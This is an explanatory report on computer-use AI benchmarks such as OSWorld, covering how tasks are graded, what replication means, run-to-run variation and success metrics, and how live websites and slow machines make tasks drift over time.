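# Computer-use benchmarks: whether their results replicate, and what makes a hard one last

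## What is a computer-use benchmark, and what counts as replicating its result?

A computer-use benchmark is a set of tasks for testing whether an AI system can operate a computer. For each task, the system reads the screen, clicks and types on a real or simulated machine, and is checked afterwards on whether it completed the task. The headline score is usually the share of tasks completed.

A computer-use benchmark tests an agent, which is a language model together with the program that shows it the computer and carries out its actions. That program, including its prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules, is called the harness (or "scaffold" in some papers). The environment is the machine with its applications, files, websites and network. The grader is the script or model that checks whether the agent completed the task. A run is one attempt at one task, and a full run is one attempt at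 every task in the benchmark.

### One task from start to score

Much of the work on desktop agents uses OSWorld, a benchmark that researchers at the University of Hong Kong and three other institutions released in April 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the benchmark and gave one of its simpler tasks as an example: "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

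That sentence is stored in a small text file. According to the OSWorld documentation, the file also holds the commands that prepare the machine, where the grader should look for the result, the expected answer, and the name of the grading function. Before the agent sees anything, the OSWorld software starts a virtual machine (a complete computer simulated inside another one) and returns it to a saved snapshot, which erases any changes from an earlier run. It then opens the presentation in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart of PowerPoint. Many OSWorld tasks begin like this, with work already in progress.

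The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction and a general prompt. In the first *OSWORLD* experiments, Xie, Zhang and colleagues told the model to reply with either a few lines of Python that move the mouse and press keys or one of three special words: WAIT, DONE, or FAIL (for a task it judged impossible). For the slides, a sensible first reply would click the second-to-last thumbnail in the side panel and then Shift-click the last one. The harness runs the code, takes a new screenshot and prompts the model again, and the next reply might copy and paste. This continues until the model replies DONE or FAIL or uses up its step budget, the maximum number of turns, which was 15 in those experiments.

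For most office tasks, the grader then fetches the finished file from the machine and either compares it with a reference file or checks particular attributes. A reference file has to settle details that the instruction leaves open, such as whether the two copied slides in this example belong together at the end or each beside its original. Task writers who foresee several good answers can list several references and accept a match with any of them. The grader checks only the final state, so an agent that duplicated the slides with a script would earn the same mark as one that used the menus.

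The mark for task *i*, call it *r*ᵢ, is normally 1 or 0, though some OSWorld graders award fractions. The benchmark score is the plain average over *N* tasks:

*S* = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *N*

### What OSWorld contains, and its relatives

OSWorld has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Xie and colleagues drew the tasks from forums, tutorials and earlier benchmarks. They cover a web browser, an email program, a media player, a code editor, an image editor, three office applications and the system's own utilities. Of the tasks, 101 need more than one application. Another 30 are impossible by design, usually because the user wants a feature the software lacks, and the correct reply is FAIL. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours building and checking the set, which has 134 grading functions.

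Most evaluations now use 361 of OSWorld's 369 tasks. The other eight depend on Google Drive, whose sign-in breaks easily when the network changes. XLANG Lab, the Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, says on its project page, *OSWorld*, that testers may leave them out. Each of the 361 tasks is worth 0.28 percentage points.

In 2024 the best agent scored 12.24%. Students new to both the tasks and the software scored 72.36%, taking a median of just under two minutes per task. The top score in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the maintainers' results table from August 2026, is 90.2%, on a version of the tasks that the maintainers had repaired in the meantime.

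This report later draws on four other benchmarks. WebArena has 812 browser tasks on copies of websites that the tester hosts. Online-Mind2Web uses live public websites. OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026, has 108 much longer desktop tasks. The median task takes a skilled human roughly 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line and no desktop.

### Why the score does not belong to the model alone

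In a computer-use benchmark, what the agent sees on each screen depends on its earlier actions. If a wrong click opens an unexpected dialog, the agent then faces a different problem from the one other agents face. In a multiple-choice test, the questions are fixed, and a script compares the letter the model returns with a key. Rewording the prompt can change the result slightly, but the model's answer to one question doesn't alter the next.

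Small differences in how often each action succeeds therefore add up over a task. The median OSWorld task takes about six actions. If each action succeeded 95% of the time and no mistake could be undone, an agent would complete 0.95⁶, or 74%, of such tasks. At 97% per action, it would complete 83%. Real agents do notice and repair mistakes, so these estimates are too low, but they illustrate how a slightly clearer screenshot or a slightly slower machine could change an overall score by several points.

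In the first OSWorld experiments, for example, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, completed 5.26% of the tasks when the harness sent it only screenshots. It completed 12.17% when the harness added the accessibility tree, a text listing of the buttons, menus and fields on the screen, meant for screen readers.

The opening screen also affects the result. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which their agents had done well, with a success rate of 50.79%, and changed the starting screen by moving the application's window, shrinking it, or covering the screen with irrelevant programs. Success fell to between 15.04% and 36.5%, depending on the change. Luck may explain some of the fall, since tasks picked because they had gone well would probably go worse on any second attempt, but it is hard to believe that luck explains all of it.

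The harness also affects how many steps a task takes. *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) describes an agent working on part of an OSWorld 2.0 task, a slide with a video of a spinning logo. The agent spent about forty steps in menus and dialogs when it had a fixed set of actions. When the harness let it run code inside LibreOffice, it opened the new presentation in one call and later filled and saved the slide in three. Under a tight step limit, that difference could determine whether the agent passes.

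### Four ways to repeat a result

Someone who reports that an OSWorld score "replicated" could mean any of four things. The table runs from the least strict to the strictest.

| Kind of replication | What somebody does again | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Regrading saved outputs | The grading | The agent's finished work |
| Rerun on the same setup | The agent's attempts, and their grading | Team, model, harness, machines |
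| Independent rerun with the developer's code | The attempts, with other people in charge and usually on other machines | Model and harness |
| Independent rerun with a newly built harness | The attempts, with other people and other code | The model |

Regrading a desktop task is harder than regrading a multiple-choice test because the grader needs the finished spreadsheet, the browser's cookies or the state of a settings file. XLANG Lab publishes the recorded runs behind its verified results, but a record of screenshots and actions can't be regraded unless the files the grader needs were also kept. Even then, the grade may change. In one task, the agent must save a blog post as a PDF, and the grader makes its reference copy from the live page. If the blogger edits the post, the same PDF could pass one year and fail the next.

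A rerun on the same setup shows how much the result varies by chance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and Xie and colleagues ran theirs at a setting that allows considerable randomness, so a second attempt at the slides may start with a different click. The maintainers' table has columns for the number of runs and their standard deviation. In Yutori's copy, the entry for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows 86.0%, one run and a standard deviation of 0.0. Variation between runs can't be measured from a single run, so the 0.0 in that entry means only that nobody had measured it.

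Having other people run the developer's code addresses a different problem, which is that testers may change the test. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) says that testers had come to use their own private environments, and that some had altered tasks to get higher scores. The lab responded by running developers' agents itself. To get onto the verified leaderboard, a developer uploads the agent's code, agrees to its publication, and lets the maintainers run it, though the model itself may stay private. Alternatively, a "trusted institution" can submit its monitoring data and recorded runs. The maintainers then inspect those runs instead of repeating them, so a result marked "verified" may not have been repeated by anyone.

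The strictest kind of replication keeps the model and uses a newly built harness. XLANG Lab did this for OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude models, working from an earlier open-source project and the companies' sample code, and calibrated the agents' performance in preliminary experiments. How much a match with the published score would prove depends on what the calibration involved. A match is weaker evidence if the testers adjusted the harness until the score looked right than if they got it on the first attempt.

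In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) instead ran six models in one common harness, with a configuration taken from an agent called GUI-Owl. They warned that this might shift some models' results. A common harness makes the models easier to compare, but a model may do worse in it than in the harness its developer would have chosen.

This is also why a failure at the strictest level is hard to interpret. If a new harness yields a lower score, the published figure may have been inflated, or the new harness may work poorly. An independent rerun with the developer's own code would help distinguish these explanations, but outsiders cannot do one if the developer keeps that code private.

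### Level, ranking and task outcome

Two full runs can rank agents in the same order but differ in level, the percentage of tasks each agent completes. Someone who wants to know whether agents have passed the human figure of 72% needs the level to replicate. A buyer choosing between two agents can accept a shift in level if it affects both and their ranking stays the same.

The ranking of models can depend on the harness, so rankings are not always more stable than scores. In the first OSWorld results, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 11.21% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 5.10% when given a screenshot and the accessibility tree. Xie and colleagues also tested the same models on the same tasks with Set-of-Mark, a format in which the harness puts numbered tags on the clickable elements of the screenshot. The order reversed, with Gemini scoring 7.79% and GPT-4o 4.59%. Both models were weak at the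 time, and Gemini's 3.2-point lead amounts to about twelve tasks, so this result is not a good reason to expect reversals this large among strong agents.

The outcome on each task is the hardest result to reproduce, and matching totals don't show that it has been reproduced. If an agent completes 60% of the tasks in each of two full runs, the runs could in principle disagree on 80% of the tasks, with 40% completed only in the first run and another 40% only in the second. In general, two runs that both complete a share *p* of at least one half can disagree on at most 2(1 − *p*) of the tasks. At 90%, that maximum is 20%, so high scores guarantee some consistency. A user who wants the same report formatted every Monday needs the agent to succeed at that task each time, which a steady average doesn't ensure.

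Checking outcomes requires the result for each task, which many score announcements omit. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld* page gives these results in a grid of 67 test subjects and all 369 tasks, showing the grader's mark wherever a result exists.

### Replication and validity

A result replicates if the same number comes out again, but it can still be wrong. Replication doesn't establish validity, which is whether the number measures what people take it to measure, in this case the ability to get things done on a computer.

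One OSWorld task requires the agent to export a table, write code that finds the "medium" price after filling blanks with the average, and save the answer. The reference answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. If Epoch AI's calculation is right, an agent that does the task correctly will be marked wrong, and all four kinds of replication will reproduce that result.

Validity can also be in doubt even when every grader works. Epoch's reviewers judged that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that in another 30% an agent could replace much of the intended clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. Many readers take an OSWorld score as a measure of how well an agent handles windows, menus and a mouse, but a perfectly repeatable gain may reflect better programming instead.

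The two aims can conflict. In July 2025 XLANG Lab released a repaired version of the benchmark after working through about 300 reported problems. It mostly changed the graders and left the instructions alone where it could. Such repairs make scores more trustworthy, but they also make the old scores impossible to reproduce on the current version, since the same finished file may now get a different mark. XLANG Lab asked people who run the latest version to compare their results with its new figures.

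## How much do results vary when the same agent is run again?

When the same agent repeats a full run, its total score usually changes by a point or two, but its results on single tasks vary much more. For *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,910 short web tasks, each built around one control such as a date picker or a slider. They ran four models, each in two harnesses, twice on a sample of 278 tasks with the same code and settings. For all eight combinations of model and harness, the two totals differed by at most 1.4 points.

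OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots alone, completed 52.5% of the 278 tasks in each of two runs. But the result changed for 48 tasks (17.3%), with 24 completed only in the first run and 24 only in the second. Tasks that the same agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails are called flaky.

### Measuring success over several attempts

Three measures describe the results when an agent attempts each task more than once. Pass@1, which most leaderboards report, is the average share of tasks the agent completes in a single attempt. Pass@*k* is the share it completes at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^*k* is the share it completes in all *k* attempts.

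To estimate them, testers give the agent *n* attempts at each task and count its successes, *c*. They then ask what would happen if they picked *k* of those *n* attempts at random:

pass@*k* = average over tasks of 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and it is zero when *b* is larger than *a*.

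Suppose an agent succeeds in six of ten attempts at a task, so its pass@1 is 60%. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts. All three are successes in 20 of them, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%. All three are failures in four of them, so pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 97%. Cubing the 60% would give 22% for pass^3, which is too high on average, because a lucky set of attempts raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

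Agents with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in reliability. An agent that completes the same 60 out of 100 tasks every time has a pass^10 of 60%, while one with a 60% chance on each task has a pass^10 of 0.6%. The second agent's pass@10 is almost 100%, but that helps only if somebody can tell which of the ten attempts worked. Because pass@*k* rises with *k* and pass^*k* falls, two agents can be compared on either measure only at the same *k*.

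### Two error bars for one score

An error bar can show how far a score would move if the agent attempted the same tasks again. Let *p*ᵢ be the agent's chance of completing task *i*, and *N* the number of tasks. If tasks succeed or fail independently of each other, the standard deviation of the total is

rerun noise = √(Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)) / *N*

Only flaky tasks add to it, because *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) is zero for a task the agent always or never completes.

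An error bar can also show how far the score would move if the benchmark's authors had collected a different set of tasks of the same kind. With *p* as the average score, that is

task-sampling error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

An agent that always completes 300 of the usual 361 OSWorld tasks, never completes 41, and completes each of the other 20 half the time would average 310/361, or 85.9%. Its score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.25) / 361, about 0.6 points. The task-sampling error would be √(0.859 × 0.141 / 361), about 1.8 points, three times as large.

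The 0.6-point error applies when comparing two versions of an agent on those same 361 tasks. The 1.8-point error applies when predicting how the agent would do on other tasks. It already includes the chance variation of a single run, so the two figures shouldn't be added together. Rerunning the 361 tasks without end would reduce it only to 1.7 points, because the rest comes from chance in which tasks were picked. Using more tasks would reduce that part.

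This affects small benchmarks most. With 108 tasks, the size of OSWorld 2.0, a score of 20.6% has a standard error from task sampling of about 3.9 percentage points, so two standard errors either way gives a range from about 13% to 28%. That range is too narrow if the score is meant to cover office work in general, because benchmark tasks aren't a random sample of that work.

A score can vary much less between runs than it would with a different sample of tasks. GPT-5 mini's two runs differed by 0.0 points, but when Guan and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 278 tasks at random, the 95% interval for its score ran from 47.1% to 57.9%.

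### Why does a desktop agent fail a task it has already completed?

On OSWorld, a large share of tasks can be flaky, meaning that the same agent completes them on some runs and fails on others. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 ten attempts at each task in a harness called Agent S3. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. Roughly 42% of the tasks were therefore flaky for this agent, and it failed the other 22% every time.

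The team then looked for causes by changing one thing at a time and giving the agents three attempts at each task under each condition. They used two paired tests, which compare each task's results under one condition with the same task's results under the other, to remove the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks.

McNemar's test looks only at tasks whose status changed. Here a task counted as reliable if the agent completed it in all three attempts. If *g* tasks became reliable under the new condition and *l* tasks stopped being reliable, the test statistic is

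χ² = (*g* − *l*)² / (*g* + *l*)

A χ² above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If 30 tasks became reliable and 10 stopped being reliable, χ² is 400/40, or 10, which is strong evidence of an improvement. If 110 became reliable and 90 stopped, the net gain is still 20 tasks, but χ² is only 2, and chance could easily explain the gain.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses smaller changes, such as a task going from one success in three runs to two, which McNemar's test would ignore. It ranks the changes in each task's number of successes by size and checks whether the increases outrank the decreases.

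The table gives pass^3, in percent, for the four main changes that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried. The last column lists the tests that showed a significant difference.

| Change | Agent | Before | After | Significant in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic decoding | Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2 | 16.6 | Both |
| | OpenCUA | 12.5 | 18.0 | Both |
| | UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2 | 20.5 | Both |
| Deterministic decoding and a fixed plan | Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2 | 21.9 | Neither |
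| | OpenCUA | 12.5 | 18.8 | Both |
| | UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2 | 16.9 | McNemar |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | GPT-5 | 45.4 | 41.6 | Neither |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2 | 55.7 | Both |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7 | 35.5 | Neither |
| Clarified instructions | GPT-5 | 45.4 | 57.6 | Both |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2 | 67.3 | McNemar |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7 | 38.2 | Wilcoxon |

The team ran three small open models with deterministic decoding. They set temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, to zero, so that each model always took the most likely next word. They also kept other requests on the same server from affecting the models' replies. Two models became more reliable and one became less so, perhaps because an agent that never varies its choices also repeats its mistakes. None became fully consistent. UI-TARS still completed 29.0% of tasks in an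 average attempt and only 20.5% in all three attempts. Since the models' own randomness had been removed, the remaining differences presumably began on the screen, for instance when a window took slightly longer to open.

The team also had each model write a plan from the instruction and the opening screenshot, then follow that plan in every attempt. This recovered most of what Qwen3-VL-8B had lost, but UI-TARS did worse than with deterministic decoding alone. Making a new plan for each attempt is therefore at most part of the problem for these models. A plan written before the agent acts may also be a bad one, and following it would then make the agent fail consistently.

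The team changed the desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone. They compared three attempts on the unchanged desktop with a set of one attempt on the unchanged desktop and one on each of two altered versions. Claude lost the most, although it was the strongest of the three agents. Kimi hardly changed, but its results already varied so much on the unchanged desktop that the alterations had less to disrupt. The team describes all five changes as cosmetic, but the time zone may not be, since some computer tasks involve dates and times. Hardware differences can also change what an agent sees, because they affect when a screenshot captures the application.

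Clarifying the instructions gave GPT-5 its largest gain in the table. One task was "Make Times New Roman the default Font." GPT-5 changed the default style of the open document, but the grader checked for a change to the program's global setting. Another task was to add a "note" to a slide. Kimi added a comment, but the grader checked for speaker notes. In cases like these, an agent can pass or fail depending on which sensible reading it happens to choose.

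To remove the ambiguity, the team had GPT-5 read the grader's code and rewrite each of the 361 instructions. They then corrected 25 of the rewrites by hand, 20 because they made a task impossible and five because they gave away too much.

Most of GPT-5's gain from clearer instructions came from a higher average success rate rather than greater consistency. Its pass@1 rose by 10.5 points, from 57.6% to 68.1%, and its pass^3 rose by 12.2. The gap between the two, which reflects inconsistency, narrowed only from 12.2 points to 10.5. Claude's gap narrowed from 9.0 to 5.8, while Kimi's widened from 15.1 to 17.3. Some of the rewriting also repaired faulty tests. One instruction specified five addresses, but the grader accepted exactly three. After the instruction was changed to specify three, the agent succeeded in all three attempts, having failed all three before.

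The team then let agents retry a failed task up to five times. GPT-5's pass^3 was 55.7% when the model was told only that it had failed, slightly below its 57.6% with clarified instructions and no retries. The score reached 63.2% when a simulated user with access to the grader's information explained what was wrong. A real user could give that kind of help, but only after noticing the failure.

Giving agents advice drawn from their earlier attempts had mixed effects. In each of two rounds, the team compared an agent's successes and failures on the clarified tasks, wrote advice based on them, and ran the agent again. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 61.8% and then to 65.1%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2%, then rose to 66.2%. The team suspects that advice based on screenshots missed much of what Claude had done, because Claude often works through code, which leaves few traces on the screen.

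No single change made any of these agents consistent. The results fit an explanation in which several small sources of variation contribute to the inconsistency, and their relative size depends on the model.

### Steadier desktop results, and what holds them steady

A newer agent gave much steadier results on a more tightly controlled set of OSWorld tasks. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks at low reasoning effort. With partial credit, it scored 87.6% once and 91.6% four times, for an average of 90.8% and a standard deviation of 1.8 points. It fully completed an average of 87.2% of the tasks per run (pass@1) and 84% of them in all five runs (pass^5).

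The agent earned full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on six tasks in none. All the variation in the total therefore came from two tasks, and the scores imply that it failed both in the same run. Each of the 50 tasks is worth two points. The rerun-noise formula would give about 1.1 points for two such tasks, but it assumes that they fail independently. If each task failed once, independently, both failures would fall in the same run a fifth of the time, so this may be a coincidence or a sign that something went wrong with that run.

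The agent's method could vary even when its results did not. On a spreadsheet task that involved cleaning up film titles, the agent succeeded all five times but took seven, six, five, six and two rounds of actions. In the longest attempt it entered formulas for successive rows separately, while in the shortest it selected the whole column and filled it with one formula.

The conditions also favoured consistency. Aggarwal and colleagues removed the OSWorld tasks that depended on the internet, which left 295, and then chose 50 on which earlier agents' results resembled their results on all 295. They ran everything on standard virtual machines and repeated attempts that failed because of infrastructure faults. An ordinary OSWorld run can go wrong in more ways. The contrast with GPT-5 in Agent S3 therefore combines a better model, a different harness, easier conditions and fewer attempts, and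 these two experiments can't separate their effects.

Totals can also be steady because an agent nearly always fails. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 170 tasks in 34 browser games. It paused the game while the model was processing and read the result from the game's internal state, which removed two common sources of variation. Two open Qwen models, each with two kinds of controls, attempted all 170 tasks ten times. Their average success rates were between 12.5% and 13.8%, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points.

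These figures are small, but the standard deviation would have been only 2.6 points even if every task had carried the same 13% chance of success. The result is good evidence that the test setup is stable, though weaker evidence that scores would be as consistent for agents that complete half the tasks, because chance can change their scores more.

Scores fall even closer to zero on tasks that span several applications. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 106 tasks on 23 real business applications, such as systems for managing customers, projects and accounts. At least two applications are needed for 99 of the tasks, and exactly three for 53. Most tasks take an agent more than 100 steps. The testers restore every application to its starting state before each task, then check the result against a list of weighted requirements.

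The best agents in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, met every requirement on only four of the 106 tasks (3.8%). Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 43.9%, and GPT-5.4 had 37.0%. GPT-5.5 completed only two tasks but had a partial score of 43.8%.

GPT-5.4 fully completed two more tasks than GPT-5.5, but its partial-credit score was almost seven points lower. The task-sampling error on a score of 3.8% is about 1.9 points, as large as the two-task lead, so that lead is no basis for ranking them. Rerunning such a benchmark would probably give a similar total each time, because an agent that misses one requirement in one application fails the whole task, however well it did elsewhere. Changes in the partial scores would reveal more about the agent's consistency, though errors in grading could also affect them, since a language model judges the requirements that fixed rules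 can't check.

### How many runs does a small improvement need?

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report a much larger experiment on repeated runs, using coding agents. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in real software and automatic tests check the repair. They combined three open models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all.

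The standard deviation between runs of the same combination ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A score published from a single run could have fallen anywhere between the best and the worst.

Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, and in some combinations the spread grew. It also lowered the score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness. Rounding in the hardware's arithmetic and the way servers group requests can still change which word a model picks when two are almost equally likely.

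Attempts by the same agent diverge early. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of attempts token by token (a token is a word or part of one). For DeepSWE-preview in the same harness, half of the pairs had diverged by the fifth token at the normal temperature and by the 56th at temperature zero. Both points are within the first 1% of a typical attempt.

Two attempts at the same task, both at temperature zero, show how a small difference in wording can decide the result. The model had to change a class in Django, a web framework. The attempts were identical for 93 tokens. Then the model wrote in one that it would search for the class, and in the other that it would check the source code. The first wording led to a search of one file and the second to a search of the whole directory. Both attempts found the right file, but after the narrow search the model put the new code in the wrong place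 and failed. After the wider search it succeeded. Desktop agents work in the same loop of reading, acting and reading again, and the timing of their screenshots can add further variation.

From the spread between runs, a tester can work out how many runs a comparison needs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true improvement, the number of runs for each agent is

*n* ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

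The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Using the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a two-point gain takes nine runs of each agent and detecting a one-point gain takes 36, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed.

A steadier agent needs fewer runs. For the 361-task example above, with rerun noise of 0.6 points, the same formula gives seven runs of each agent to detect a gain of one point and two runs to detect a gain of two. Either way, a one-point lead from a single run of each agent is very weak evidence, but testers often have nothing better because full runs are expensive. The formula accounts only for rerun noise, so 36 runs could show that one agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not that it is better on others.

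With only one task, differences between runs can't average out across tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each program by the chance that it would rank a late flight above a punctual one, and ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. After they excluded runs that broke the rules, the typical standard deviation within a combination was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst combinations. A comparison based on three runs of each combination would have put the weaker one ahead between 28% and 44% of the time.

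### Are stronger agents steadier, or only closer to the ceiling?

When stronger agents are run again, their results change on fewer tasks. This is partly because high scores limit how much two runs can differ. For example, two runs that both score 95% can disagree on at most 10% of the tasks.

One way to allow for this is to compare the agent with an imaginary one that has the same average score, *p*, and the same chance of success on every task. Two runs of the imaginary agent would disagree on a share 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the tasks. Dividing the observed disagreement by that share gives a ratio near 0 if almost every task's outcome is fixed in advance, and near 1 if the results are as random as the average score allows. The table gives this ratio for the eight pairs of runs from Guan and colleagues. Browser-Use is a harness that also gives the model the structure of the web page and lets it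 take several actions per turn.

| Model | Harness | Average score | Tasks that changed | 2*p*(1 − *p*) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Browser-Use | 95.1% | 2.5% | 9.3% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Screenshots | 87.4% | 9.4% | 22.0% | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Browser-Use | 87.1% | 5.8% | 22.5% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 mini | Browser-Use | 86.7% | 7.9% | 23.1% | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Browser-Use | 85.4% | 9.0% | 24.9% | 0.36 |
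| GPT-5.4 mini | Screenshots | 80.6% | 12.2% | 31.3% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Screenshots | 77.0% | 13.7% | 35.4% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 mini | Screenshots | 52.5% | 17.3% | 49.9% | 0.35 |

The share of tasks whose result changed between runs falls from 17.3% to 2.5% as scores rise, but the ratio has no clear trend. GPT-5 mini was about as consistent for its score at 52.5% as it was at 86.7%. The ratios are rough because there were only two runs (the 2.5% in the top row is seven tasks), but they suggest that higher-scoring agents are more consistent mostly because their scores are close to the maximum.

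The OSWorld figures from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fit this too. The gap between pass@1 and pass^3 was widest for the agents of middling ability, at 15.1 points for Kimi and 12.2 for GPT-5. It was about 10 or 11 points for the three small models, which completed between 23% and 33% of tasks, and 9.0 for Claude. The weakest agents did not have the widest gap, so in these results consistency did not simply increase with ability.

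The harness also affects how consistent an agent is. In the coding experiment, Devstral 2 completed 63.5% of tasks in an average run with a minimal harness, and 76.2% at least once in five attempts. With the other harness and a temperature of zero, it averaged only 35.4% but completed about 60% at least once in five attempts. It could sometimes complete many of the tasks it seemed unable to do with that second harness.

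GPT-6 Astra looks like an exception. On the 50 tasks from Aggarwal and colleagues, pairs of its runs gave different results on an average of 1.6% of tasks, compared with 22.3% for an agent equally likely to pass every task. The resulting ratio of 0.07 is far below any in the table. But the ratio depends heavily on the six tasks that GPT-6 Astra never completed. If those tasks are faulty and no correct work could pass them, the highest achievable score is 88%.

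There are signs that some of the six tasks are impossible. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and two other settings of GPT-6 Astra either matched the score of 91.6% or came within two points of it, and no configuration beat it in the main comparison. But the agent completed at least one of the six tasks when the testers gave it a faster connection to the screen, so they can't all be impossible. If the other five are, the ratio on the remaining 45 tasks is 0.30, which would make GPT-6 Astra no steadier for its level than the much weaker agents in the table. If all six tasks are sound, it really is steadier. More runs wouldn't settle this, but having a person do the six tasks by hand and submit the work to the graders could.

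## Does the test environment stay the same over time?

An OSWorld task can change even if nobody edits its files. The virtual machine starts from the same snapshot every time, but it has an internet connection, and in some tasks the agent has to visit websites that their owners keep changing. This is called drift, a change in the environment after the benchmark's release that alters what a task requires or whether an agent can do it.

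Averaging over more runs reduces chance variation but doesn't remove drift. If a website blocks the testers' machines, ten runs on the same afternoon will all fail the tasks that use that site, and their agreement will make the score look more trustworthy than it is. Drift also complicates comparisons between years, because an agent tested in 2026 faces a different web from one tested in 2024.

### How a task changes when nobody edits it

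One OSWorld task relied on speedtest.net's option to export results as a CSV file. The site later removed that option. When XLANG Lab repaired the benchmark in July 2025, it noted that the removal had changed the task, although the instruction was the same. An agent now has to notice that the option is gone, and a grader that still requires the exported file will fail the agent whatever it does.

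A new page layout can break the grader even when the task can still be done. Epoch AI cites a task that asks for the cheapest New York hotel for two adults next weekend on TripAdvisor. The grader finds certain page elements by their absolute XPath, a route through the page's structure such as "third box, second column, first link". If TripAdvisor inserts a box higher up, the route leads to the wrong element or to nothing, and the grader rejects a correct search. Web addresses change too. Some OSWorld graders read the address of Apple's product comparison page to see what the agent selected, and Apple changed the format of that address.

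Sometimes a website is unchanged but the agent can't access it. Budget.com, a car rental site, began showing CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors. Connections to the games shop Steam timed out, and NBA.com restricted access by country. A site may also show different pages to different visitors. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergence WebVoyager* that the sports site ESPN may show or hide ice hockey on its homepage depending on the visitor's location, so the same task takes more steps in some countries than in others.

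Some benchmark tasks name dates that have since passed. WebVoyager, which has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, includes more than 75 with fixed dates, such as finding a hotel in Bali for the first days of January 2024. Testers commonly move the dates forward, in one case by eight months, but many don't report how. A later date can make a task longer, because the agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. Other WebVoyager tasks depend on the time of day, such as finding a locksmith that is "open now".

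OSWorld's tasks could also fail because of where their files were stored. The maintainers kept the starting files and the graders' reference files on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked downloads for everybody whenever too many people had fetched them. The maintainers moved the files to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

A slow computer can spoil a task before the agent begins. In one task, the agent must copy a screenshot from the desktop to the cursor's position in a LibreOffice Writer document. The setup script opens the document and presses the down key eight times, a hundredth of a second apart, to move the cursor from the first line to the ninth. If Writer is still loading, the keystrokes don't reach the document. The agent may then paste the picture at the cursor, as instructed, but the grader will check for it somewhere else.

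On Amazon's cloud, LibreOffice could take a minute to open the first time because a new machine loads disk contents only when needed. XLANG Lab made the setup wait until the file was open, adjusted the pauses for different machine types, and cut the disk image from 50 to 25 gigabytes.

### How much of OSWorld depends on the live web?

Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld tasks, or about 36 of the usual 361, rely on live data from the internet. Aggarwal and colleagues kept 295 offline tasks. If they started from the same 361, they removed 66, or 18%. The number they removed may be higher than Epoch AI's estimate because a task can need a connection without relying on data that changes, for instance to install an extension.

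In a newsletter on how testers run benchmarks, Epoch AI judges that the environment usually affects scores less than the harness does, unless the environment is broken or agents can exploit it. That seems right for most OSWorld tasks on most days. But an agent that scores 90% fails only about 36 tasks, about as many as rely on live data. At that level, a few broken websites could cause a noticeable share of the failures.

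### How fast do live-web tasks expire?

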